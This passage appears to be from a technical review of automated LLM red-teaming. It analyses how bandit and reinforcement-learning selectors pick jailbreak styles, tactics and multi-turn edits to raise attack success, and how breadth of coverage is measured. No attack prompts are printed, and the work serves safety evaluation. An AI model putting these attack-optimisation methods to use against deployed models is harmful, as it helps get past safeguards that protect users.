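| GPT-4o-mini | historical scenarios (22.7%) | uncommon dialects (45.6%) | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o | historical scenarios (23.7%) | slang (45.8%) | 7.3% |

The two rules have the same most-picked style only on Llama-3.1-8B. On GPT-4o, the style ε-greedy picked most is one of the three that UCB picked least. The paper's diagnosis follows UCB's picks for GPT-4o, which it describes as most affected by historical scenarios and role play, but follows ε-greedy's picks for GPT-3.5-turbo, which it describes as more vulnerable to uncommon dialects and hypotheticals.

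Early luck can produce such disagreements. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example of a bandit that tries two arms once each and then always picks the one with the higher average. If the better arm fails on its only trial and the worse arm succeeds, the bandit never returns to the better arm, because that arm's average stays at 0 while the worse arm's average stays above 0. With success rates of 30% and 20%, this happens with probability 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%.

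The random picks in ε-greedy eventually correct such errors, but slowly. With ε = 0.1 and ten styles, the rule randomly picks any given style only once in 100 attempts on average. A style with a true success rate of 30% has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row. If that happens at the start, it may take hundreds of attempts before the style gets enough trials for its estimated success rate to recover.

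ε-greedy collected very little evidence about the attack styles it chose least often. On GPT-4o, it chose uncommon dialects 0.2% of the time. With 104 requests and at most ten attempts each, that is one or two attempts, which is too few to conclude that GPT-4o resists uncommon dialects.

*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) studies whether repeated clinical trials with the same bandit reach the same conclusions. When two treatments are equally good at first, ε-greedy comes to favour one by chance, and the favoured treatment varies from trial to trial. This happens even with 100,000 patients per trial, because the rule turns a tiny difference between two averages into a strong preference. A softmax rule, which raises an option's probability gradually as its average rises, avoids this if it keeps a fixed amount of randomness.

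In *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) simulated 20,000 runs of 10,000 picks between two identical arms. UCB1 split its picks almost evenly in most runs, while Thompson sampling sometimes gave nearly all of them to one arm. A large share under UCB is therefore better evidence of a real difference than a large share under Thompson sampling. UCB picked historical scenarios most often on all three GPT models.

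UCB1 keeps the sum of average reward and bonus nearly equal across styles, so a style with a smaller bonus must have a higher average. If the GPT-4o run made between 400 and 1,040 attempts, the shares imply that historical scenarios had an average reward 19 to 28 points higher than slang. This supports UCB's answer over ε-greedy's, but there was only one run per model. If all three runs used the requests in the same order, some easy early requests could also have favoured the same style each time.

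Repeating the runs with the requests in a new random order each time would settle much of this. If one style is clearly the best against a model, both rules should pick it most often in nearly every run. If several styles are about equally good, the style ε-greedy picks most often will change from run to run, while UCB will divide its picks fairly evenly among them.

An evaluator who only wants a diagnosis doesn't need a bandit. Ten attempts at each of 104 requests are enough to try every style once on every request. Each style then has 104 trials, and a success rate near 30% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) supports equal trials. It proves that low regret conflicts with identifying the best arm, as Shi and colleagues described, and recommends uniform exploration as a benchmark when there are many trials.

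Even this full test would measure each style together with its generator. If slang does well against GPT-4o, the slang generator may just be better than the others. Comparing target models helps because they all face the same generators, so a style that works unusually well on one model reveals something about that model.

Such differences between models probably exist. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) used bandits to choose among 70 attack options on 15 open models. The bandits were trained on 9,036 requests, about 129 per option, and tested on a separate set. On safety-trained models such as the gpt-oss family, the learned choices raised attack success by around 40% compared with the options that worked best on average across models.

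### When full reinforcement learning adds to a bandit

Red-Bandit's attempts are separate, so a bandit is enough by the test given earlier. Planning ahead could help if the attempts were turns in a conversation or successive edits to the same prompt.

In *TrailBlazer*, Yoon, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose among five ways of editing a prompt. Each edit starts from the result of the previous one, so a choice affects later steps even if the target model is never shown the earlier attempts. The network also receives a record of recent steps, including prompts, edits, rewards and features of the responses. They compared this with RLbreaker, an earlier method that uses the same edits and reward but gives its network only the current prompt.

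| What the network receives | Success on Llama-3.2-11B | Success on gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt only (RLbreaker) | 37.2% | 4.5% |
| Current prompt and recent steps | 60.3% | 74.8% |
| The same, with learned weights on the recent steps | 95.5% | 85.3% |

These gains on 156 test requests are far too large to be due to chance. They show that a memory of earlier attempts helps, but not that planning does. A contextual bandit could use the same record as features and pick the edit with the highest immediate reward. The comparison includes neither such a bandit nor random choice among the five edits.

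*Automated Red Teaming using Reinforcement Learning*, a Stanford course project by Villalta, Lopez and Correa, does include random choice. The students built a smaller system modelled on TrailBlazer, with a 1.5-billion-parameter target model that sees the recent conversation. They trained the selector on five-turn conversations and tested it on 100 conversations at each of several lengths.

| Turns allowed | Random choice | Learned choice | Difference |
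|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| 3 | 43% | 47% | +4 points |
| 5 | 44% | 52% | +8 points |
| 8 | 52% | 60% | +8 points |
| 10 | 45% | 57% | +12 points |

We would expect this pattern from a selector that gives up early success for later success. But none of the four gains is convincing alone, because the standard error of each difference is 5 points for one turn and about 7 for the longer conversations. Noise also shows in the results for random choice, which did worse with ten turns than with eight even though extra turns can only add chances to succeed. The students also found that in some "successes" the target model merely repeated the prompt.

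Another reason for doubt is that the students' best selector, when trained further, still chose each of its five edits about 20% of the time. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread its choices, stayed near 1.60, and the maximum for five options is ln 5, or about 1.609. If it drew edits with the same probabilities in the tests, its choices were almost random, and any real advantage would have to come mainly from its other output, a set of weights that control which earlier turns the rewriting model emphasises. If it instead always took the most probable edit, very small learned preferences decided its choices.

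The students also tested a version without history. At five turns, it succeeded in 14 of 30 conversations, the same as random choice, while the version with history succeeded in 18 of 30, against 13 for random choice. These samples are small. The test also removed history from the selector, the rewriting model and the target model at once, so it can't separate the effect of each removal.

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers trained language models to write the user's messages, either one message or two. By the earlier test, the one-message version is a contextual bandit and the two-message version is a decision process. The researchers ran each version three times on five target models, and the table gives averages over the five models.

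| Behaviour the test looks for | One message | Two messages | Models on which two did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracting a correct answer | 41.8% | 38.7% | 3 of 5 |
| Ignoring a preference the user stated earlier | 14.6% | 19.3% | 5 of 5 |
| Producing listed harmful text | 76.8% | 35.0% | 1 of 5 |

The extra message helped consistently only on the task about preferences. On harmful text, the success rate fell by more than half. A two-message policy could in principle learn to make its first message effective, so it probably scored lower because it was harder to train. Huang and colleagues suggest that more turns make it harder to work out which message earned the reward.

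Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, addressed this problem directly. They trained a model to write the messages in five-turn conversations and gave each turn its own training signal,

A = I + α · F,

where I measures how the turn's immediate reward compares with that of other conversations about the same request at the same turn, and F does the same for the total reward of all later turns. With α = 1, the method succeeded on 97.9% of requests on average over four target models and three benchmarks, with three conversations per request. A variant that sets the weights automatically reached 98.3%. The best earlier method, which gives every turn credit for the final turn's reward, reached 86.6%.

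Assigning credit to individual turns therefore seems to matter, but the benefit of planning is still unclear. When the variant with automatic weights succeeded, the first unsafe response came at turn 1.67 on average, so few earlier turns could have helped produce it. The main results also compare only versions that count future reward. Comparing α = 0, the equivalent of γ = 0 in the medical study, with α = 1 for the same number of calls to the target model would show how much planning adds.

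## Adaptive Instruction Composition: learned against random combination of test instructions

Red-Bandit chooses among ten attack styles, few enough to try each one many times. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a selector, built at the US bank Capital One, for a pool far too large for that. The pool comes from WildTeaming, an earlier method that collected 50,500 harmful requests (the topics) and 13,311 tactics. Each test instruction combines a topic with one or more tactics, and a language model writes the test prompt from it. Combining one topic with one tactic gives about 672 million possible instructions, and using two tactics gives almost 9 trillion. The main experiments use one tactic per instruction.

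WildTeaming chooses its combinations at random. Adaptive Instruction Composition chooses them with a contextual bandit and keeps everything else the same, so comparing the two shows the effect of learning.

### One trial

Each run has 10,000 trials, and each trial goes as follows:

1. The program draws 500 topic-tactic pairs at random.
2. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers. The program compresses this to 10 numbers and joins the topic's 10 to the tactic's 10.
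3. A neural network with 2,201 weights gives each pair a score.
4. The program puts the highest-scoring pair into a fixed instruction, and the model Mixtral-8x7B writes a test prompt from it.
5. The target model responds, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 judges the response. The reward is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 otherwise.
6. The program adjusts the network's weights with one training step on the results so far.

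After a success, the program blocks that pair of topic and tactic for the rest of the run, but can still use the topic with another tactic. Both methods use a filter that restarts the trial if the written prompt has strayed from its topic.

Over a run, the network scores five million pairs, less than 1% of the pool, and the target model receives only 10,000 prompts. The same pair almost never comes up twice, so the selector has to learn from similar ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) gives some theoretical support for considering only a few candidates. With very many arms, ordinary UCB explores too much, but running it on a random subset of about √T arms for T trials (about 100 arms for 10,000 trials) gives regret that grows at the best possible rate. However, the proof covers a single fixed subset, while Adaptive Instruction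 Composition draws a new one every trial. In practice, raising the number of candidates from 500 to 1,000 or 1,500 made no measurable difference.

### Neural Thompson sampling and the parameter λ

Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps a separate distribution for each arm, which is useless if nearly every arm is new. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, instead compute the distribution from a neural network, which can do it for any arm with known features. In the Capital One version, the reward of a pair with features x has mean and variance

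μ(x) = f(x; θ)

σ²(x) = λ · g(x)ᵀ U⁻¹ g(x).

Here f is the network's output and θ its weights. The gradient g(x) lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. The matrix U starts as λ times the identity matrix, and after each trial the program adds g(x)g(x)ᵀ for the pair it tested. A pair gets a high variance if its prediction depends on weights that had little effect on the predictions for pairs tested earlier. The program draws each pair's score from a normal distribution with this mean and variance. To save computing time, it keeps only the diagonal of U.

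At the start λ has no effect on the variance, because it cancels: λ · g(x)ᵀ(1/λ)g(x) is just the squared length of g(x). (The paper describes λ as determining the initial uncertainty, which doesn't follow from its formula.) What λ controls is how fast the variance shrinks afterwards. The constant term in the network's last layer is the easiest example, since its gradient is always 1. After n trials it contributes

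λ / (λ + n)

to the variance. After 100 trials this alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.10 if λ is 1, and 0.01 if λ is 0.01. The other weights add more.

This noise matters a lot because the program picks the highest of 500 draws. Even if all 500 pairs were equally good, the highest score would be about three standard deviations above the average. Noise can therefore raise a pair's score by 0.3 when the standard deviation is 0.10, enough to hide a large difference in predicted success, but by only 0.03 when it is 0.01. A high λ keeps the choices close to random for longer.

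Zymet and colleagues tested a cautious learner with λ = 1 and an aggressive one, which used λ = 0.1 on Mistral-7B and λ = 0.01 on two Llama models. Besides affecting the noise, λ holds the network's weights near their starting values during training, but the noise seems to matter more. On Mistral-7B, a learner with λ = 0.01 reached a success rate of about 78% by the end of its run, and one with λ = 1 but the standard deviation of the noise cut to a tenth reached about 75%. These two settings have about the same noise late in a run, when the variance is roughly proportional to λ. A version with UCB also reached about 75%.

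Theory offers little assurance that the method will work here, so the case for it has to come from experiments. Zhang and colleagues proved that regret grows roughly like d√T, where d measures how complex the set of contexts is. Their proof needs a hidden layer whose width grows with the sixth power of both the number of trials and the number of arms. For 10,000 trials and 500 candidates, that means more than 10⁴⁰ units, before constants, and this network has 100. Their own experiments also used 100, and they acknowledge the gap. Deb, Zuo and colleagues showed in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) that d can grow so fast that the bound becomes linear in T and guarantees nothing.

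### More successes, mostly on the same topics

The next table gives the results for 10,000 trials per run. The counts of distinct topics and tactics include only successful attempts. Topic similarity is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of successful topics, so a higher value means less variety.

| Target model | Selector | Success rate | Distinct topics | Distinct tactics | Topic similarity |
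|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random | 0.252 | 2,408 | 2,293 | 0.168 |
| Mistral-7B | Cautious | 0.363 | 3,021 | 2,904 | 0.152 |
| Mistral-7B | Aggressive | 0.567 | 2,613 | 4,068 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random | 0.088 | 864 | 876 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3-70B | Cautious | 0.155 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.152 |
| Llama-3-70B | Aggressive | 0.450 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.240 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Random | 0.183 | 1,763 | 1,696 | 0.164 |
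| Llama-3.3-70B | Cautious | 0.247 | 2,240 | 2,136 | 0.155 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Aggressive | 0.558 | 1,900 | 3,435 | 0.240 |

(One entry is probably a copying error. Random choice had 876 successes on Llama-3-70B, and 876 random draws from 13,311 tactics would almost certainly include some repeats. About 848 distinct tactics would be normal.)

With 10,000 trials, the standard error of each success rate is at most 0.005, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. But the paper gives only one figure per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown. The aggressive learner more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate on all three models, while the cautious one raised it by 35% to 77%. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports the doubling as a result for the system as a whole.

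The number of topics rose much less than the number of successes. On Mistral-7B, the aggressive learner had 2.25 times as many successes as random choice but only 9% more distinct topics. Its 3,152 extra successes added 205 topics, or one for every 15. The cautious learner had 44% more successes and 25% more topics, or more than one extra topic for every two extra successes. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive learner succeeded five times as often as random choice and covered 22% more topics, while the cautious one succeeded 77% more often and covered 53% more.

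Random choice does well on this count because it rarely draws the same topic twice. On Mistral-7B, 96% of its successes were on distinct topics, against 46% for the aggressive learner. That learner mostly repeated topics at long intervals. Each reported stretch of 500 consecutive successes covered 367 to 486 distinct topics, but the whole run of 5,673 successes covered only 2,613. Its topics also became more similar, with an average similarity of 0.147 in the first 500 successes and 0.332 at the end. The cautious learner's average similarity stayed between 0.148 and 0.159.

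The aggressive learner did not narrow its tactics in this way, and still used about 480 different ones per 500 successes. Zymet and colleagues take this as a sign that the target models guard against certain kinds of topic more than certain kinds of tactic. The results would also fit if the tactic had little influence on the prompt that Mixtral writes, because the network would then have little to learn about tactics.

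The trade-off between success and variety depends on the settings. In a further test, each instruction contained three tactics and λ was 0.01. On Mistral-7B, the learner had 5,414 successes on 3,663 topics, compared with 2,503 successes on 2,387 topics for random choice with three tactics. The learner had nearly as many successes as the aggressive learner had with one tactic, and it covered 40% more topics. On Llama-3.3-70B, the extra tactics reduced the number of successes from 5,579 to 3,711 but raised the number of topics from 1,900 to 2,725.

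Other evidence on whether learning narrows a test is mixed. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a prompt-writing model with a reward for success alone, against a defender that was also learning. In three runs, the first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, while the average distance between prompts written for the same request fell by 37% to 39%. Some of that fall may come from length, because the trained model wrote longer prompts and the embeddings of long prompts are closer together. Among prompts of similar length, the fall was 28% to 32%. Prompt length could also inflate the Capital One figures for similarity between whole prompts, which rose from 0.271 to 0.336 on Mistral-7B, but it can't affect the count of topics. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, however,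 the more successful of the trained generators also produced more varied successes, although an untrained model's successes were slightly more varied still.

### A list of weaknesses or a rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish safety tests that produce examples of bad behaviour, as a kind of "existence proof", from tests that measure how often it happens. These two kinds of test need different selectors.

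A team that wants a list of weaknesses should count distinct topics, and the cautious learner found the most in all three single-tactic comparisons. The aggressive learner is better for a team that has already decided to repair a particular weakness and needs many examples of it as training data. A team that wants breadth could also block a topic after its first success, instead of blocking only the pair, or reward breadth directly.

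Such a list doesn't tell the team where the target model is weakest. Of the cautious learner's successes on Llama-3-70B, 24% fell in a cluster about mental health, 18% in one about fraud and cybercrime, and 15% in one about medical misinformation. If mental health also makes up about 24% of the pool, the model isn't especially weak there. The shares for random choice would settle this, but the paper doesn't give them. The number of clusters is no better a guide, because a cluster needed at least 15 members and the aggressive learner had almost three times as many successes as the cautious one. The aggressive learner's successes formed 24 clusters, and the cautious learner's formed 14.

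A team that wants to estimate a success rate should draw pairs at random. The random rate of 25.2% on Mistral-7B, with a 95% interval of about 24.4% to 26.1%, estimates how often a pair from this pool succeeds, given this prompt writer, filter and judge. The aggressive learner's 56.7% does not estimate a fixed rate, and it would probably have been higher after a longer run.

The learned success rates also make the models look more alike. Under random choice, the success rate on Mistral-7B was 2.9 times that on Llama-3-70B. Under the aggressive learner it was 1.3 times as high, and Llama-3.3-70B came within a point of Mistral-7B. The values of λ differed, so the tests weren't quite the same. The similarity matters because, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains, the value of a test depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models.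 A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

Unlike in Red-Bandit's main results, the classifier that supplied the reward also measured all these rates, so the rates for learned combinations may partly reflect the classifier's mistakes.

### Using a trained selector on another model

Zymet and colleagues also trained selectors on one target model for 10,000 trials and then used them on another for 5,000 trials, without further learning.

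| Trained on | Tested on | Cautious | Aggressive | Random choice on the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B | 0.312 | 0.555 | 0.252 |

Every transferred selector beat random choice. The cautious selector trained on Mistral-7B even did better on Llama-3-70B than the one trained there, which scored 0.155. That comparison is biased toward transfer, because the 0.155 includes early trials, before the selector had learned from any results, while the transferred selector had finished learning. The same bias affects the paper's finding that the aggressive selector from Llama-3-70B kept 98% of the success rate on Mistral-7B (0.555 against 0.567). Its 0.555 is about 71% of the 0.78 success rate that a learner with the same λ reached on Mistral-7B by the end of its run.

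The paper concludes that the selectors found weaknesses that the models share. That may be right, but the tests of each model also used the same prompt writer and judge. A selector that learned which topics Mixtral writes about most persuasively, or which ones Llama Guard 2 flags most readily, would transfer just as well. Changing the prompt writer and judge along with the target model would separate these explanations.

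### Embeddings and computing cost

The selector can only generalise if pairs with similar features have similar success rates, so the choice of embedding should matter. An ablation on Mistral-7B compared the sentence encoder SBERT with the older model BERT. Unlike BERT, SBERT is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together and others further apart. The selector learned faster and reached a higher success rate with SBERT than with either of two versions of BERT's embeddings. Compressing each text to 10 numbers also worked better than keeping 50, probably because a smaller network needs fewer trials. Adding a second hidden layer to the network didn't help.

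A run took 10 to 12 hours, on seven GPUs when the target was Mistral-7B (70 to 84 GPU hours) and on ten when it was Llama-3-70B (100 to 120 GPU hours). Running the three language models took up nearly all of this time, and random choice took about as long. One of the GPUs trained the selector. If random choice doesn't use that GPU, then on Mistral-7B it found about 36 distinct topics per GPU hour, compared with 39 for the cautious learner and 34 for the aggressive one. The selector's network has only 2,201 weights and hardly needs its own GPU. Both learners would beat random choice without a GPU set aside for it, but the saving in GPU hours is modest if the goal is a list of topics.

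### The HarmBench comparison

Zymet and colleagues trained the aggressive selector for 10,000 trials on WildTeaming's data, stopped updating it, and then tested it on 400 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. For each behaviour, it picked a tactic from 500 candidates, and the program kept trying until HarmBench's classifier classed an attempt as successful or 150 attempts had failed. The selector succeeded on 100% of behaviours with Mistral-7B and 93.4% with Llama-3-70B, compared with 97.6% and 67.2% for the best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo. The researchers took the figures for all the rivals from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper rather than running those methods under their own conditions. The comparison may be unfair because the number of attempts may differ between methods.

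The result is an ASR@150, on which even a weak method can score highly. A method with a 3% chance of success per attempt has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 150 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this effect on Llama 2 7B by sending each of 160 plain requests 50 times at a high temperature, which makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best specialised method in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, independently each time, 78% of behaviours would count as successes within 150 attempts even if the target model never misbehaved.

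The published comparison lacks a baseline that chooses tactics at random with the same 150 attempts. On WildTeaming's own topics, random pairs succeeded against Llama-3-70B 8.8% of the time. If every HarmBench behaviour were that easy, random choice would succeed on nearly all of them within 150 attempts. Some behaviours are surely much harder, so learning may well have helped, but we can't tell how much without that baseline.

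## Rewarding breadth, and what a coverage score shows

In the Capital One tests, the aggressive learner had far more successes than random choice, but mostly on topics it had already covered. An evaluator can discourage such repetition by rewarding breadth as well as success. This requires a number for breadth, and researchers use the word "coverage" for at least four different ones:

- how well the domain terms in a response match a reference list, as in the medical study's terminology score
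- the share of cells in a grid, such as risk category by attack style, that a test has filled
- the average distance between the test prompts, usually measured between their embeddings
- the share of the target model's real failure modes that a test has found

A safety team mostly cares about the share of real failure modes, which is also the hardest to measure because it requires a complete list of them. Software security comes closest to having one. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) compares scanning tools with a database of known flaws and computes

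recall = known flaws found / (known flaws found + known flaws missed).

Even there, the list of known flaws has gaps. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that search computer systems for flaws, points out that a real flaw missing from the list can count as a false alarm until an expert reviews it. Nobody has a comparable list of flaws for a language model.

### How the four numbers can disagree

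Suppose a medical chatbot has eight faults unknown to its testers. The testers draw a grid of three risks (wrong doses, missed emergencies and privacy leaks) by three kinds of user (a patient, a relative and a student). In test A, they ask one question per cell, and all nine answers reveal the same fault: the chatbot treats any false statement in the question as true. In test B, they ask nine questions about doses, all as a patient. The answers reveal five faults: the chatbot confuses units, ignores age, ignores kidney disease, misses drug interactions and uses an outdated limit. These answers are also longer and more technical than those in test A.

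| Measure | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Terms used from a list of 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Grid cells filled | 9 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Distance between prompts | high | low |
| Real faults found | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Test A wins on the grid and on distance, but test B gives the developers much more to repair.

*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what determines the distance between test prompts. With one embedding model, two prompts for the same harmful request had an average similarity of 0.72 if they used the same strategy and 0.65 if they used different ones. Prompts with the same strategy but different requests averaged 0.35. Across two embedding models and two lists of strategies, changing the request reduced similarity two to five times as much as changing the strategy. Distance between prompts therefore mainly measures how varied the topics are.

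To correct for this, Song and colleagues remove information about the request from the embeddings before measuring distance. The correction can reverse a ranking. On AdvBench, prompts from an earlier method, Jailbreak-R1, were further apart than CoFiBreak's before the correction (0.41 against 0.37) but only about half as far apart after it (0.19 against 0.36). CoFiBreak's training rewards something close to the corrected distance, so the corrected comparison favours CoFiBreak.

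Distance can also hide differences in strategy. By this measure, Tava's three training runs look alike, since the prompts lost a similar share of their spread in each. But at the end of the first run, one of seven families of strategy accounted for 79% of the successes, while the largest family in the third run accounted for only 32%. (An automated labeller assigned the families, and no person checked them.)

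### Rainbow Teaming's grid

The grid of risk category by attack style comes from *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which adapted an evolutionary algorithm from 2015 called MAP-Elites. Each cell stores the best prompt found for it so far. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later extension, lists the steps of MAP-Elites:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random.
2. Change it to make a new prompt.
3. Measure how well the new prompt works and which cell it belongs to.
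4. Store it if that cell is empty or if it beats the prompt already there.

Rainbow Teaming first picks a cell, then has a language model rewrite a stored prompt to fit it. It compares prompts only within a cell, so it keeps a mediocre prompt in a difficult cell even if prompts in other cells work much better. A search for the highest success rate would abandon that cell.

This rule also means that a filled cell does not necessarily contain a failure, because any prompt can fill an empty cell. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) therefore reports both how many cells the search has filled and how many have a score for misaligned behaviour above 0.5. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a run activates, and separately reports the number of distinct vulnerabilities per unit of time.

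A grid full of successful prompts may still reveal few distinct weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that describes Rainbow Teaming, notes that a prompt that works in one scenario may work in another after small changes. This makes the grid quicker to fill, but ten cells may then all show the same weakness, as in test A. Rainbow Teaming uses BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, to compare prompts. BLEU can detect near-copies, but it can't detect when differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness.

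The main alternative, novelty search, needs no grid. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that novelty search rewards distance from what the search has already found, instead of or in addition to success.

### A bonus for each new cell

In a 2026 course project at Stanford University, two students added a 10 by 10 grid of the Rainbow Teaming kind to a reward. They trained an attacking model with 8 billion parameters to hold three-turn conversations with a target model of the same size. Apart from a term that keeps the attacker close to its original behaviour, the reward was

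r = S + α · C.

S is 1 if the judge finds a harmful response in the conversation and 0 otherwise. Another language model assigned each conversation to a cell. C is 1 for the first success in a cell and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus. The first success in a cell is therefore worth 1 + α, and each later success in that cell is worth 1.

Each run had 500 training conversations, followed by 500 test conversations in which the attacker no longer learned.

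| α | Success rate in the test | Cells with a success in the test | Cells with a success in training | Share of test successes in the top two cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 91.4% | 24 | 35 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 74.8% | 16 | 22 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 34.6% | 8 | 22 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 67.6% | 25 | 39 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 91.6% | 18 | 28 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 76.4% | 28 | 45 | 31% |

In the test, the bonus raised the number of cells in only two of five runs, by one and by four. The gain of four cells came with a success rate 15 percentage points lower. (For α = 0.5, an appendix gives 28 cells instead of 25.) Each setting was run only once, so these gains are weak evidence. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the success rate fell from 75% to 35% and then rose to 68%, which suggests that training runs differ widely for reasons that have little to do with the bonus.

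The attacker succeeded in 6 to 17 fewer cells in testing than in training. The students explain that the attacker keeps changing during training, so its successive versions together reach more cells than the final version alone. They treat the drop as a failure to generalise, which is right if the goal is to produce a trained attacker. But a team that wants a list of the target model's weaknesses can also use the training successes, because the target model never changed. By that count, the largest bonus added ten cells.

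The students then penalized further visits to a cell with C = −0.5 once more than half of the last eight attempts there had succeeded. With α = 0.5, the penalty gave the project's best breadth, 32 cells, with a success rate of 85.6%. With α = 0.3, it raised the count from 8 to 13 cells, but with α at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the count fell to 1, 10 and 8. The 32 is the highest of more than a dozen results, so a repeat would probably give a lower number.

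Errors in assigning conversations to cells could also inflate all these counts. The run without a bonus had 457 successes in the test, so if the classifier had put 2% of them into random wrong cells, about nine cells could have looked filled by mistake. The students checked the reliability of their cells by counting those in which more than 70% of attempts succeeded, and 23 of the 24 passed. But when an attacker succeeds 91% of the time, a cell that contains only misplaced conversations will usually pass too.

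### Rewarding distance and variety of strategy

CoFiBreak rewards breadth without using a grid of cells. A prompt earns a reward for using strategies that are rare among other attempts at the same request, and another for being far from other prompts after the request has been removed from the embeddings. Only attempts above an effectiveness threshold can earn these rewards. Song and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and tested each version with five attempts at each of 30 requests.

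| Version | Success on a single attempt | Distance between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| No reward for rare strategies | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No reward for distance | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| No threshold for effectiveness | 41.3% | 0.321 |

The version without the threshold has the most varied prompts and the fewest successes. A search can evidently raise its diversity score with prompts that don't work, so an evaluator should compute diversity only on the successes.

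In another test, they scaled all the diversity rewards up and down together. Within five attempts, the attacker succeeded on all 30 requests at a low weight, 28 at the weight used in the main experiments, and 22 at about twice that weight. Even at the highest weight, distance stayed well above its level without a diversity reward. A moderate reward for breadth therefore does little to reduce the attacker's success rate here, although 30 requests are too few to detect a small loss.

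The strategy count is better evidence of breadth than the distance. Song and colleagues labelled successful attempts using a list of 397 fine-grained strategies that was not used in training. An attacker with more successes will usually show more strategies, so they compared attackers at equal numbers of successes and averaged the counts over 80 random orders. Against three frontier models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, an earlier method that rewards only success.

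Variety can depend on which models the prompt writer trains with, as well as on the reward. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains a prompt writer in rounds alongside a defending model and an evaluating model. The writer's diversity score was 0.588 with a penalty for repetition and 0.514 without it, but only 0.156 when the writer trained without the other two models. A changing opponent doesn't guarantee variety, though, because Tava's prompt writer also trained against a defender that was learning, and its prompts still became less varied.

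### CART: breadth through rules for choosing tests

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) builds breadth into the choice of tests instead of the reward. It first tests each of 12 risk categories once, then mostly uses Thompson sampling to pick a category, counting each failure as a success. Every fourth test draws on a case from an existing collection. A test-writing model then writes the prompt, which must differ from the 12 most recent prompts and the five that revealed the highest risk.

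One run of 99 tests shows how little the first scan can reveal. CART tested each of the 12 categories once and found no failures, then found its first on test 13. Of the 87 tests after the scan, 58 went to the two weakest categories, and the highest risk score reached 4.37 out of 5. The other ten categories had about four tests each, including the scan. If a category has no failures in four tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level.

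Zhang and colleagues also compared strategies across 49 runs. The most common strategy, drawing on stored cases, gave breadth with a moderate failure rate. Other strategies gave depth by placing a known weakness in a misleading context, applying pressure or varying an earlier test. Misleading contexts produced the highest failure rate. The researchers warn that an early success can draw the search toward similar strategies, and that risks with more source material are easier to retrieve.

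Under this selection rule, early luck can strongly affect which category is tested next. Suppose the first scan finds a failure in only one of the 12 categories. That category's distribution is then Beta(2, 1), while the others have Beta(1, 2). It has a 43% chance of being tested next, compared with about 5% for each of the others, even if all the categories are in fact equally weak.

The 49 runs paired each of seven models as test-writer with each of the seven as judge, always with Kimi K2.6 as the target. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%.

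| Model | Average failure rate as test-writer | Average failure rate as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 28.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 28.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 28.1% |

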